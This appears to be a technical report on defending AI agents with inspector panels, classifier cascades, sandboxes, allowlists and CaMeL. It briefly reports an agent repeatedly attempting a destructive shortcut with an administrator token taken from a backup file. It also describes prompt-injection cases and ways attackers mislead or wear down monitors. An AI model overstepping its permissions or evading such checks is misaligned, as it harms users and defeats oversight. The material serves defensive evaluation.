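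Hu and Wang also point out that blocking on any alarm can catch more attacks just by raising more alarms. A single inspector on a stricter setting could, like the panel, flag 5.9% of harmless files, and it would then miss fewer than 20% of the dangerous ones. The fair comparison is between the panel and that stricter inspector.

### When inspectors share their mistakes

Models that read the same file are unlikely to err independently. As a simplification, suppose that with probability 0.4 all three inspectors share a single verdict, and that otherwise their verdicts are independent. Each inspector still misses 20% of malicious files and flags 2% of harmless ones. If one flag is enough to block a file, the miss rate is now 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 0.8%, or about 8.5%, more than ten times the 0.8% for fully independent inspectors.

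| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Any flag blocks | 0.8% | 8.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 14.2% | 0.12% | 0.87% |
| Unanimity | 48.8% | 37.3% | under 0.001% | 0.80% |

When inspectors' errors are correlated, every rule for combining their verdicts performs more like a single inspector. This means fewer false alarms when any one flag blocks a file and fewer misses when all inspectors must flag it, but it also removes much of the benefit of adding inspectors.

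Adding inspectors doesn't solve the problem. In this model, blocking a file when any of nine inspectors flags it still misses 8.0% of dangerous files, because all nine return the same verdict on two files in five, and that shared verdict is wrong for 20% of the dangerous ones. The false-alarm rate also rises from 4.3% to 10.8%.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

The effective number of inspectors is the number of fully independent inspectors that would carry the same information as the panel:

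> effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

Here k is the number of inspectors. The correlation between two inspectors is 0 if one's errors give no information about the other's, and 1 if they always err on the same items. The formula comes from survey sampling. When k measurements have the same variance v and an average correlation r, their mean has a variance of (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). The effective number is how many independent measurements would give a mean with the same variance. In the model above the correlation is 0.4, so three inspectors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more could never raise the effective number above 2.5 (1/0.4).

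*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for language models by having nine models from seven families answer the same questions and comparing their errors. The main tasks were language inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. None involved malicious files. Three datasets each supplied 1,000 items with labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two answers.

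| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single model | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the majority vote beat the best member by 0.2 points, which is within the noise, and on the other datasets it did worse. Agreement was also weak evidence of being right, since when all nine models gave the same MNLI answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli tried cleverer ways to combine the votes, including weighting each model by its measured accuracy, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy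 predicted for independent errors.

Comparing a panel with its best member slightly understates the panel's value, because an operator needs labelled items to find out which member is best. The average model scored about 67.5% on MNLI, so an operator without labels who picked a model at random would usually have done worse than the panel.

A more serious objection is that people disagree about many of these sentences. If nine models all choose a reasonable minority reading, their answers count as nine shared errors. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. The figure was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also a generation or more old, and newer ones could be more or less alike.

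Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Because they used the same three collections of sentences, this confirms that a much larger panel adds almost nothing on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the result carries over to security. Two other measures gave higher figures. The panel matched the spread of human opinion as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, and a measure of how varied the panel's errors are gave 4.2 to 6.5.

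### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number describes how much averaging helps, so it is a reasonable guide to majority votes. It is a worse guide to panels that block on any flag, because they stop a malicious file if even one inspector flags it.

On MNLI, the average model was wrong on about 32% of the items, but at least one of the nine models was right on 94.9% of them. This helps little when choosing between labels, because nobody knows which model to believe. It is more useful to a panel that looks for danger, because the panel acts on a single alarm and accepts the extra false alarms.

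The same correlation can produce very different rates of shared misses. In the simple model, nine inspectors that each miss 20% of dangerous files, with a correlation of 0.4, all miss the same 8.0%. If file difficulty instead varied continuously (following a beta distribution), and the inspectors erred independently on files of the same difficulty, all nine would miss only about 2.0% with the same miss rate and correlation.

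The continuous version fits Kohli's data much better. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the MNLI items, while the continuous version predicts about 4.7% and the simple model predicts 12.7%. An estimate of "two effective votes" is therefore no reason to dismiss a panel that blocks when any member raises a flag. The operator should count the attacks that every member misses, because the average correlation doesn't determine that number.

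### What makes inspectors differ

Using models from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's MNLI results, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families had 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

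A mediocre inspector can improve a panel more than another good one if it makes unusual mistakes. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The swaps raised the panels' measured variety by 25% to 56% and their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. An operator needs labelled examples to find out which inspectors make unusual mistakes.

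Rewording the question didn't make the judges more independent. Kohli found 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes on MNLI across changes in wording, label order and randomness. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the figure fell to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same wrong answers. But all of these versions asked the same thing, so these results don't show what happens when inspectors ask different questions about a file.

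#### Replacing a vote with a test

An inspector that isn't a language model seems more likely to make different mistakes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) tested this with seven models that judged whether each of 3,241 computer programs was correct. Shu then replaced one of the seven votes with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests.

Replacing one vote can change a majority decision only when the vote was 4 to 3, which happened for 16.2% of the programs. When the tests ran only on those programs and their result always replaced a vote on the winning side, the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. But the partial tests alone were 87.6% accurate, so letting the panel outvote them reduced accuracy. In 370 of the panel's 569 original errors, at least five models agreed on the wrong answer, so replacing one vote could not have corrected them.

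The partial tests had an advantage because the full set of tests defined which programs were correct. A correct program passes every test, so the partial tests never rejected one and erred only by accepting programs with bugs. They also did worse on programs that divided the models, scoring 81.7% on those where the models split 4 to 3, so even a very different kind of check can be less accurate on the same items.

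These judges were a little more independent than the ones in the sentence tasks. Their mean correlation was 0.28, so seven of them were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Inspecting a script is more like judging whether code works than like judging sentences, but buggy code usually isn't disguised to look correct.

An operator should choose a rule for combining verdicts that suits the inspectors. For example, one inspector might read the Planet Fitness helper's decompiled code, another might compare the command with the analyst's request, and a third might run the helper in a sealed copy of the workspace with a made-up client request. If only the third detects an attempt to send the request to a stranger, the other two could overrule it under majority voting. A check that rarely raises false alarms and has evidence the others lack should be able to block the file by itself. Majority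 voting is better suited to inspectors that answer the same question from the same evidence.

### When hostile text misleads the inspectors

The calculations so far assume that errors are accidental. An attacker can also write a file to mislead the inspectors, and the combining rule determines how many inspectors the attacker has to fool.

| Rule for three inspectors | Fooled inspectors needed to pass a dangerous file | Fooled inspectors needed to block a harmless file |
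|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks | 3 | 1 |
| Majority | 2 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 3 |

The last column matters because an attacker could try to make the panel so annoying that the user turns it off. Blocking on any flag protects best against a hidden attack but worst against this tactic.

Some panels average danger scores instead of counting votes, which can let one misled inspector outweigh the others. If three inspectors score a file 9, 9 and 0 out of 10, the average is 6, and a panel that blocks at 7 lets the file through. A panel that used the median, 9, would block it. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proves that if judges have any chance of failing in a biased way, the error of the average grows with the size of the bad scores, and adding judges doesn't limit it. The strongest form of this result requires scores outside the normal scale. On a fixed scale of 0 to 10, one of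 three inspectors can move the average by at most 3.3 points, which is still enough to let the file through in this example.

One remedy for corrupted judges is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. If each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median. In tests with 13 models, it had about 19% less error than averaging when the corrupted judges gave scores that looked plausible individually but not together. Averaging is better when the errors are random noise. No such method is reliable once half the judges are corrupt, because the bad scores are no longer a minority.

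Acharya and colleagues corrupted the scores directly, so their experiment doesn't show how often a hostile file can mislead a majority of inspectors. This is a reasonable concern because every inspector reads the same text. The false claim of approval in Ray's experiment worked on most of the judges, and a median can't correct for a sentence that misleads most of a panel. Inspectors that never read the attacker's prose, such as one that records network connections, are harder to mislead this way.

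Judges also fail without any attacker. On one multilingual dataset, the smallest of the 13 models produced unreadable output for 33% of the items, which the software recorded as zeros. In a panel that scores danger, zero would mean "harmless". It is safer to treat a missing verdict as a reason to block or ask, as GitHub Next's Canary does.

### Detectors for malicious skills

Panels of language models judging sentences can only suggest how a security panel would perform. The nearest direct evidence comes from public hubs for sharing agent skills, which use automatic detectors to find malicious skills. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They tested each detector that uses a language model with three different models.

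Two of the detectors combine fixed rules with a language model in opposite ways. Cisco's skill-scanner keeps every finding from either source, so the model can add findings but never remove them. NVIDIA's skillspector also uses the model to look for problems, but then runs another pass in which the model discards findings it can't confirm.

| Detector | Version | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
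|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | Rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | With Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-scanner | With GPT-5.4 | 11.9% | 16.6% |
| skillspector | Rules only | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| skillspector | With Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| skillspector | With GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |

With Qwen3.6, keeping every finding gave few misses but more false alarms, while requiring confirmation reduced the false alarms but left many more misses, as expected from how the two rules combine findings. With GPT-5.4, however, skillspector became the stricter of the two, so the choice of model can matter as much as the combining rule.

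#### True findings that a later check dismissed

A reviewer that can cancel an alarm works like a unanimity rule, because an attack is blocked only if both the finder and the reviewer flag it. Across the runs with all three models, skillspector's final pass let through 109 malicious skills that its rules alone would have blocked. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which also reviews its own findings, dismissed a correct finding in 324 of its 412 misses. Skill-vetter, a community-made detector, did so in 151 of its 177 misses. These counts can include the same skill up to three times, once for each model.

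The reasons for dismissal also overlap. In 92 cases, skill-vetter recognised a malicious instruction but passed the skill because it contained no executable code. AI-Infra-Guard did the same in 90 cases. An agent can follow a written instruction just as well as it can run a script, so a panel of these two would share an important weakness.

Dividing the work between inspectors can also leave gaps. The language model in skillspector is instructed not to report certain patterns, because the rules are supposed to catch them. When the rules missed an attack of this kind, neither part reported it. An operator who gives each inspector a speciality should test attacks that no speciality clearly covers.

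False alarms also had shared causes. Of the 2,790 mistaken findings that Yang, Ying and colleagues examined, 36% concerned access to credentials or local data, and every detector that raised false alarms raised some of this kind. One skill for making phone calls set off an alarm because it sent its access key to the service that issued it, which is the normal way to log in. If several inspectors object to the same ordinary behaviour, a majority vote won't remove the false alarm.

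#### The missing measurement

When detectors' errors have the same causes, that suggests the errors are correlated, but it doesn't show how strongly. Two detectors can both flag skills because of credentials and still flag different ones. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran all the detectors on the same skills, so they could calculate how often two detectors miss the same skill, but they don't report it.

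In the published totals for Qwen3.6, skill-vetter missed 62 malicious skills and skill-scanner missed 43. If either could block a skill, the pair would miss between 0 and 43. They would miss about 3 if their errors were independent, and about 22 if the errors had a correlation of 0.39, as on MNLI. The pair would also block between 105 and 142 of the 591 harmless skills, compared with 105 for skill-scanner alone. Without knowing how much the errors overlap, an operator can't tell whether adding skill-vetter would remove nearly all of skill-scanner's misses or none.

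Anthropic's table of testers and its classifier reports the overlap between two inspectors judging dangerous commands, but one of them is a tired person, so the table gives little idea of how much two models would overlap.

#### Rerunning or rewriting one detector

Detectors that use a language model can give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. When Yang, Ying and colleagues ran each detector three times with Qwen3.6 on a set of skills from real hubs, the verdict changed for 16% of the skills with skill-scanner, 33% with skill-vetter, 57% with skillspector and 64% with AI-Infra-Guard. The overall scores changed much less, which hid this inconsistency. Running one detector three times is therefore somewhat like using several inspectors. It can smooth out random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

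Improving the prompt can also help more than adding another inspector. The researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the mistakes they had found, then tested it on new skills. With GPT-5.4, on a set of 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, average misses fell from 10.7 to 6.3 and average false alarms from 66.3 to 8.7. No rule for combining three copies of the original detector would match that result unless the copies made very different errors. With Qwen3.6 on an unfamiliar benchmark, however, misses rose from 109 to 114 of 154.

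### Inspectors that debate

Inspectors can also discuss a case before they decide. MADRA, a guardrail for robots, has several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is dangerous. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five other guardrails in a simulated household. The attacks were disguised harmful instructions from a user, not hostile files.

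MADRA had the second-best detection rate of the six guardrails. On average, it missed 22% of the attacks, and 13% ended in the harmful outcome, compared with 48% when the robot had no guardrail. RoboSafe ranked first, missing only 7%, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, so it is hardly usable.

The debate added 9.7 seconds per task, while guardrails that call a single specialised model took less than one second. Safe tasks took 2.67 times as long with MADRA as without a guardrail.

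Two of the faster guardrails might together do nearly as well as MADRA. Given only the text of the instruction, Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 40% of the attacks and EMBGuard missed 33%, but they were weak against different kinds. EMBGuard missed 65% of the attacks from a method called RoboPAIR, while Llama Guard missed only 15%. If a flag from either one blocks the instruction, the pair can't miss more of any kind of attack than the better of the two does alone. Averaged over the five kinds, the pair would miss at most 23%, close to MADRA's rate, and add little more than a second of delay even if the two ran one after the other. But it would also raise every false alarm that either raises alone, and nobody has tested it on this benchmark.

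The comparison doesn't show whether debate itself helps, because MADRA also differs from the others in its models and instructions. A direct test would have the same agents vote without debating first. Acharya and colleagues note that debate makes judges depend on each other by design. That can help if one agent points out evidence the others overlooked, but it could also let a planted argument spread from one misled agent to the rest.

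### How to test a panel

An operator can decide whether to use a panel by running every candidate inspector on the same attacks and the same harmless files, and saving each verdict. The combining rules can then be compared without running any inspector again. A panel is worth considering if it meets these conditions:

1. It catches attacks that the agent and the best single inspector both miss. Comparing it with the average member is too easy a test. GitHub Next's three cheap models, for example, did no better together than Claude Opus 4.8 did alone.
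2. It still does better when the single inspector is allowed the same number of false alarms. The operator can make the single inspector stricter until the two rates match, then compare the misses.
3. It beats three runs of the best inspector, and one run with improved instructions. Otherwise the extra models aren't contributing anything of their own.
4. Attacks written to fool one member usually fail against enough of the others to block the file. Ordinary test attacks can't establish this, so someone has to tune attacks against each inspector and try them on the rest.
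5. It reaches a verdict before the action runs. A panel that blocks on any flag can't approve a file until its slowest member has finished. A majority panel of three can stop once two members agree, which would happen after the first two verdicts for about 96% of harmless files if each member independently flags 2%.

The operator also needs enough attacks to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Only attacks on which the panel and the single inspector disagree help show which is better. If the panel catches three attacks that the inspector misses, and misses none that the inspector catches, a split that one-sided would still occur by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). With six such attacks, the probability falls to about 3%. If the best inspector misses 2% of attacks, the operator would need about 600 attacks to see six extra catches, even with a panel that catches half of those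 misses.

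## Dividing the compute budget

The combined miss rate is the agent's miss rate multiplied by the guardrail's conditional miss rate, so halving either one halves the number of successful attacks. An operator should therefore spend the next dollar where it cuts the combined miss rate by the largest proportion, taking false alarms into account.

Comparing improvements in percentage points can mislead, because the same reduction in miss rate can prevent more attacks at one layer than at the other. Suppose the agent misses 20% of attacks and the guardrail misses 30% of those, so 6% succeed. Lowering the agent's miss rate by 5 points, to 15%, prevents a quarter of the successful attacks, while lowering the guardrail's by 5 points, to 25%, prevents a sixth.

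This rule ranks the options but doesn't tell the operator when to stop buying. For that, the operator can divide the full cost of an option by the number of extra attacks it stops:

> break-even = (inspections + extra false blocks + delay, all in dollars) / extra attacks stopped

The option pays for itself if a successful attack would cost more than this.

### A more careful agent leaves harder attacks

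Changing one of the two miss rates can change the other. Suppose the agent fails on 20 attacks and the guardrail catches 14 of them, so 6 succeed. The operator then spends more compute on self-inspection, which stops 10 of the 20. If those 10 are a fair sample, the guardrail misses 3 of the remaining 10, and the number of successful attacks halves as expected.

But extra caution probably helps most with the more obvious attacks, and the guardrail was already catching many of those. In the worst case, all 10 attacks that the extra caution stops are among the 14 that the guardrail caught. The same 6 attacks then succeed despite the extra spending, and the guardrail's conditional miss rate rises from 30% to 60%.

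The result is milder in the earlier example with easy and hard attacks, where about 6 attacks got past both checks. If the agent learns to stop every easy attack and cuts its misses on the hard ones from 35% to 20%, its failures fall from 20 to 10. The guardrail then misses 35% of the attacks that get past the agent, up from 31%, so 3.5 attacks succeed. That is a 44% drop, compared with 50% if the guardrail's miss rate had stayed the same.

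None of the experiments described so far measured a guardrail's conditional miss rate before and after an improvement to the agent, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. The safe course is to measure the combined miss rate again after each improvement to either defense, because whichever improvement the operator makes first will make the next one look less useful.

### A worked example

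This example uses invented inputs. An agent handles 100,000 tasks, 100 of which contain an attack, and fails to stop 20 of those attacks. Each inspector examines every task once for $0.01 and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. A false block costs $2, roughly the price of a few minutes of someone's time. Delay is assumed to cost nothing.

One available guardrail mostly repeats the agent's reading and misses 80% of the attacks that got past the agent. Another uses different evidence and misses 30% of them. The operator could also run two or three guardrails of the second kind and block a task when any of them flags it. Their errors have a correlation of 0.4 in the simple panel model used earlier.

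| Setup | Successful attacks | False blocks | Inspection cost | Break-even for the last purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20 | none added | none | |
| Guardrail that repeats the agent's reading | 16 | 400 | $1,000 | $450 |
| One inspector with different evidence | 6 | 400 | $1,000 | $130 |
| Two such inspectors | 3.5 | 638 | $2,000 | $590 |
| Three such inspectors | 2.7 | 876 | $3,000 | $1,950 |

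Either guardrail alone costs about $1,800, including false blocks, but the one that uses different evidence stops 14 attacks, while the other stops 4.

With three inspectors, the panel misses 13.6% of the attacks that reach it (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 0.3³), or about 2.7 of the 20. The second and third inspectors together add $2,000 in inspections and about $950 in false blocks, and they stop 3.3 more attacks, so the pair is worth buying only if a successful attack costs more than about $900. Taken separately, the second inspector breaks even at $590 per attack and the third at $1,950. For an operator who thinks an attack would cost $1,000, only the second is worth buying.

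The $900 figure depends heavily on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, it would be about $2,100, because the extra inspectors would mostly repeat the first. The pattern of shared errors matters less. If the difficulty of the attacks varied continuously, as in the model that fitted Kohli's data better, the figure would be about $790.

The break-even also depends on how often attacks happen. With 10 attacks in 100,000 tasks instead of 100, the operator pays almost the same amount to stop a tenth as many, and the break-even rises to about $9,000. Few operators know their attack rate to within a factor of ten, so it is probably the least reliable number in any real calculation.

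#### The same money spent on the agent

Suppose the operator has one inspector with different evidence and considers improving the agent's self-inspection instead of adding a second inspector. The improvement costs another cent per task, halves the agent's misses, and makes the agent refuse 1% of harmless tasks. The total cost is about $3,000, two-thirds of it from refusals.

If the guardrail's conditional miss rate stays at 30%, successful attacks fall from 6 to 3 and the break-even is $1,000. If the remaining attacks are harder and the rate rises to 45%, 4.5 attacks succeed and the break-even is $2,000. In both cases, the second inspector is the better buy because it breaks even at $590. Without refusals, though, self-inspection would cost only $1,000 and could break even at about $330. Which option is better therefore depends on the refusal rate, and Liu and colleagues found that a safety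 guide the agent always loads can push that rate far above 1%.

### Inspecting only the risky actions

The example was based on one inspection per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 48 tool calls per task on APEX-Harm. If the panel checked every call, it would run 48 times as many inspections and produce about 48 times as many false blocks. If each attack still had only one call that gave it away, the break-even for the two extra inspectors would rise from $900 to about $43,000. The choice of which actions to inspect can therefore matter more than the number of inspectors.

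Now suppose the extra inspectors examine only the riskiest tenth of the tasks. Their cost falls to about $295. If all the attacks are in that tenth, the two inspectors still stop 3.3 more attacks, and the break-even falls from $900 to $90. If only half are, it is $180. In general:

> new break-even = old break-even × share of tasks inspected / share of attacks among them

An operator who picked tasks at random would gain nothing, because both shares would be the same. Picking well lowers the cost of each stopped attack but lets more attacks through. If half the attacks are outside the risky tenth, about 4.4 succeed instead of 2.7. Extending the panel to the other nine-tenths would then break even at about $1,600. The real thresholds would be somewhat higher, because risky actions probably set off more false alarms than ordinary ones.

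Both commercial systems described earlier select actions in this way. In Trębacz and colleagues' sample of 10,000 actions, the sandbox left only 720 for the reviewer. At one cent each, those reviews would cost $7.20, compared with $100 for reviewing every action. Auto mode skips file reads and edits inside the project folder. It is the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so many operators use this selection rule without having chosen it.

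The share of attacks among the selected actions is harder to find. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. Machine Heart's summary of the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives a miss rate of 81% over 128 scenarios. That figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and involved no attacker. But the summary also reports that many risky changes bypassed the classifier because the agent made them by editing files, which is a real drawback of checking only selected actions.

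### Cascades

A cascade is a sequence of checks in which one that uses little compute runs on everything and one that uses more runs only on what the first flags. Auto mode's two-stage classifier works this way, and its quick first stage is instructed to err towards blocking. Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What Anthropic measured | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
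|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, from real employee traffic | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

#### What the second stage saves

The first stage flagged about 850 of the 10,000 real calls. The second stage reasoned about only those calls and cleared all but 40.

The average compute per call is the compute for the first check, plus the share of calls it flags times the compute for the second. If a reasoned verdict took ten times as much compute as a quick one (an invented ratio), the cascade would use 18.5% as much as reasoning about every call. Anthropic saves more compute by giving both stages the same input apart from the final instruction. The second stage can then reuse almost all of the first stage's processing, so it adds little beyond the reasoning itself.

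#### What it costs in misses

The second stage can only clear alarms, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed. It raised the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. It wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the synthetic leaks that reached it.

The figures for overeager actions are imprecise because they come from only 52 cases. A measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The same pattern appears in the much larger set of synthetic leaks, which makes the direction of the effect more believable than its size.

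More reasoning about the same evidence may not remove these misses. Most of the ones Anthropic examined came from misreading the user's permission, and Anthropic found no prompt change that fixed this without unacceptable drawbacks.

A second stage might do better if it had new evidence. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it had only the proposed change and perhaps some surrounding context. These problems were programming mistakes, not attacks, but the comparison supports spending the second stage's budget on opening files and running tests as well as on longer reasoning.

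#### Cascade or panel

A cascade blocks a call only if every stage flags it, so it saves compute by skipping the remaining stages once one stage clears the call. A panel of the same two stages that blocks a call if either one flags it would miss at most 6.6% of the overeager actions and block at least 8.5% of the harmless calls.

The panel would also have to run the reasoning stage on the 9,150 calls that the first stage passed, because a first-stage flag settles the panel's verdict. The cascade runs the reasoning stage only on the 850 calls that the first stage flagged.

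The choice depends on the cost of a false block. Per 10,000 harmless calls, the second stage prevents 810 false blocks, which saves $1,620 if each costs $2. If we assume an invented rate of one dangerous call for every 10,000 harmless ones, the second stage adds about 0.1 misses, so dropping it would save money only if a dangerous action cost more than about $15,600.

In auto mode, however, a false block usually leads only to a retry. If a retry costs 10 cents, the threshold is only about $780. That is too low for a long session, because harmless work would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed calls at a false-block rate of 8.5%, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

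An operator can also combine both rules. The low-compute stage can send most alarms to a reasoning stage that may clear them, while an alarm from a particularly reliable check blocks the action directly. One such check is a sealed test run that records an attempt to email a stranger.

### Limits that don't depend on detection

Inspectors and careful agents both have to recognise an attack to stop it, but a limit on what the agent can do works even if the attack goes unrecognised. If scripts have no network access, the Planet Fitness helper can't send its email, however innocent its code looks.

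Willison argues for such limits with the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The tool the agent is told to use is also malicious and steals all the data it can reach. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, because fetching files before a test is ordinary work. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

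Dhuri's experiment with coding agents tested an enforced gate as well as written rules. The gate is a program that refuses forbidden requests before they reach the service, and it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one run, OpenCode tried a destructive shortcut seven times, using every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file. None of the seven requests reached the service, which shows that a gate can stop an agent that keeps trying. But the agents rarely tried anything forbidden, with or without the gate, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a gate is needed.

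#### Fixing the boundary first

OpenAI advises Auto-review users to "fix the boundary first" if too many ordinary actions need review. An operator can give the agent write access to the specific folders it needs, and allow specific commands instead of everything that begins with `python` or `curl`. In the break-even formula, this lowers the share of actions inspected without lowering the share of attacks among them, if the newly allowed actions are safe.

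OpenAI (2026) describes its own setup in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Administrators require a sandbox that users can't switch off. Network rules allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Engineers can view proposed code changes or check a server's status without approval, because those commands only read data. Auto-review handles requests to go beyond these limits.

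Allowed actions are supposed to be safe, but with untrusted files it is easy to allow one that isn't. OpenAI gives `cargo test` and `pnpm run lint` as examples of suitably narrow rules, but both can run code that the project supplies. If a stranger wrote that code, the rule lets it run without review. Anthropic treats package managers' run commands as a way to execute arbitrary code, and its auto mode suspends rules that allow them. OpenAI's examples are reasonable for a trusted project, but Anthropic's caution makes more sense for a downloaded one.

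Tight limits also burden users in ways that token spending doesn't measure. Anthropic notes that each new capability in a sandbox needs configuring, and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who find the restrictions frustrating switch to a mode with no enforced limits. A slightly looser sandbox can therefore be safer than a strict one if it keeps users from turning the limits off.

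#### How much an allowlist leaves open

An allowlist permits named tools or actions and refuses everything else. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much unnecessary power such limits leave an agent. For each of 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, they generated calls that the task did not need. They tested whether each defence would allow those calls, whether or not an agent had ever proposed them.

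In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool with different details, so a list of permitted tool names has to allow both or neither.

The "unneeded power" column gives the share of unneeded calls that each defence allowed, weighted by harm. A reversible read counts 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or other people counts 27. Every defence that relies on a model uses Claude Sonnet 5.

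| Defence | Unneeded power left open | Needed calls allowed | Tasks with every needed call allowed | Attacks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the tool names each task needs | 35.5% | 100% | 92 of 92 | 99 of 609 |
| List of exact calls, from the answer key | 0.2% | 91% | 71 of 92 | 1 of 609 |
| Progent, in which a model writes a list for each task | 10.3% | 90% | 70 of 92 | 34 of 609 |
| Permission Assistant, in which a model judges each call | 8.1% | 96% | 82 of 92 | 25 of 609 |
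| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 37 of 92 | 16 of 609 |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | not measured | 74 of 581 |

The last column is close to a conditional miss rate, because it assumes that the agent has already proposed the attacker's calls. The simple list of permitted tool names would have stopped 84% of the attacks with no model calls. That is a best case, since Sharma and colleagues took the names from the benchmark's solutions, and an attacker who knew the list could choose a harmful action that used only permitted tools. But a list like this takes so little compute that it is worth trying before adding an inspector.

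Auto mode's row is less comparable than the others. The researchers had to put each call in the system prompt to get Claude Code to propose it, and some calls never reached the classifier. Auto mode also aims to block destructive and external actions, which is a looser standard than refusing everything a task doesn't need.

Tighter limits don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. Two of the defences left the agent with almost the same amount of power, yet their effects on task completion differed by 37 points. A single refused call can make a whole task fail, so an operator should count completed tasks as well as permitted calls.

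#### Keeping untrusted content from choosing actions

CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and others in 2025, goes further than an allowlist. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted content, and writes a short program of tool calls. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, such as summarising an email, a second model with no tools reads it and returns the result as a value. The software tracks where each value came from and can refuse a call on that basis, for example if it would send private data to someone without permission to see it.

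A planted instruction can change a value or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action, however persuasive the instruction is.

In the Planet Fitness task, the planner would write its program before the helper printed its demand for the analyst's exact words, so the planner would have no reason to include a second run with those words attached. CaMeL would not stop a helper that did its damage on the first run, because the analyst asked for that run, so the operator would still need a sandbox for the script.

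In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They ran attacks on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, and measured completed work both there and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Each pair of figures gives the result without CaMeL, then with it.

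| Model | Successful attacks | AssetOpsBench tasks completed | MultiAgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 88.4% → 67.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |

Across these models and a fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the two older models, which also lost the most completed work on MultiAgentDojo. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL made it less useful and showed no security benefit. The attacks were fixed, though, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a zero success rate does not imply immunity to an attacker who adapts.

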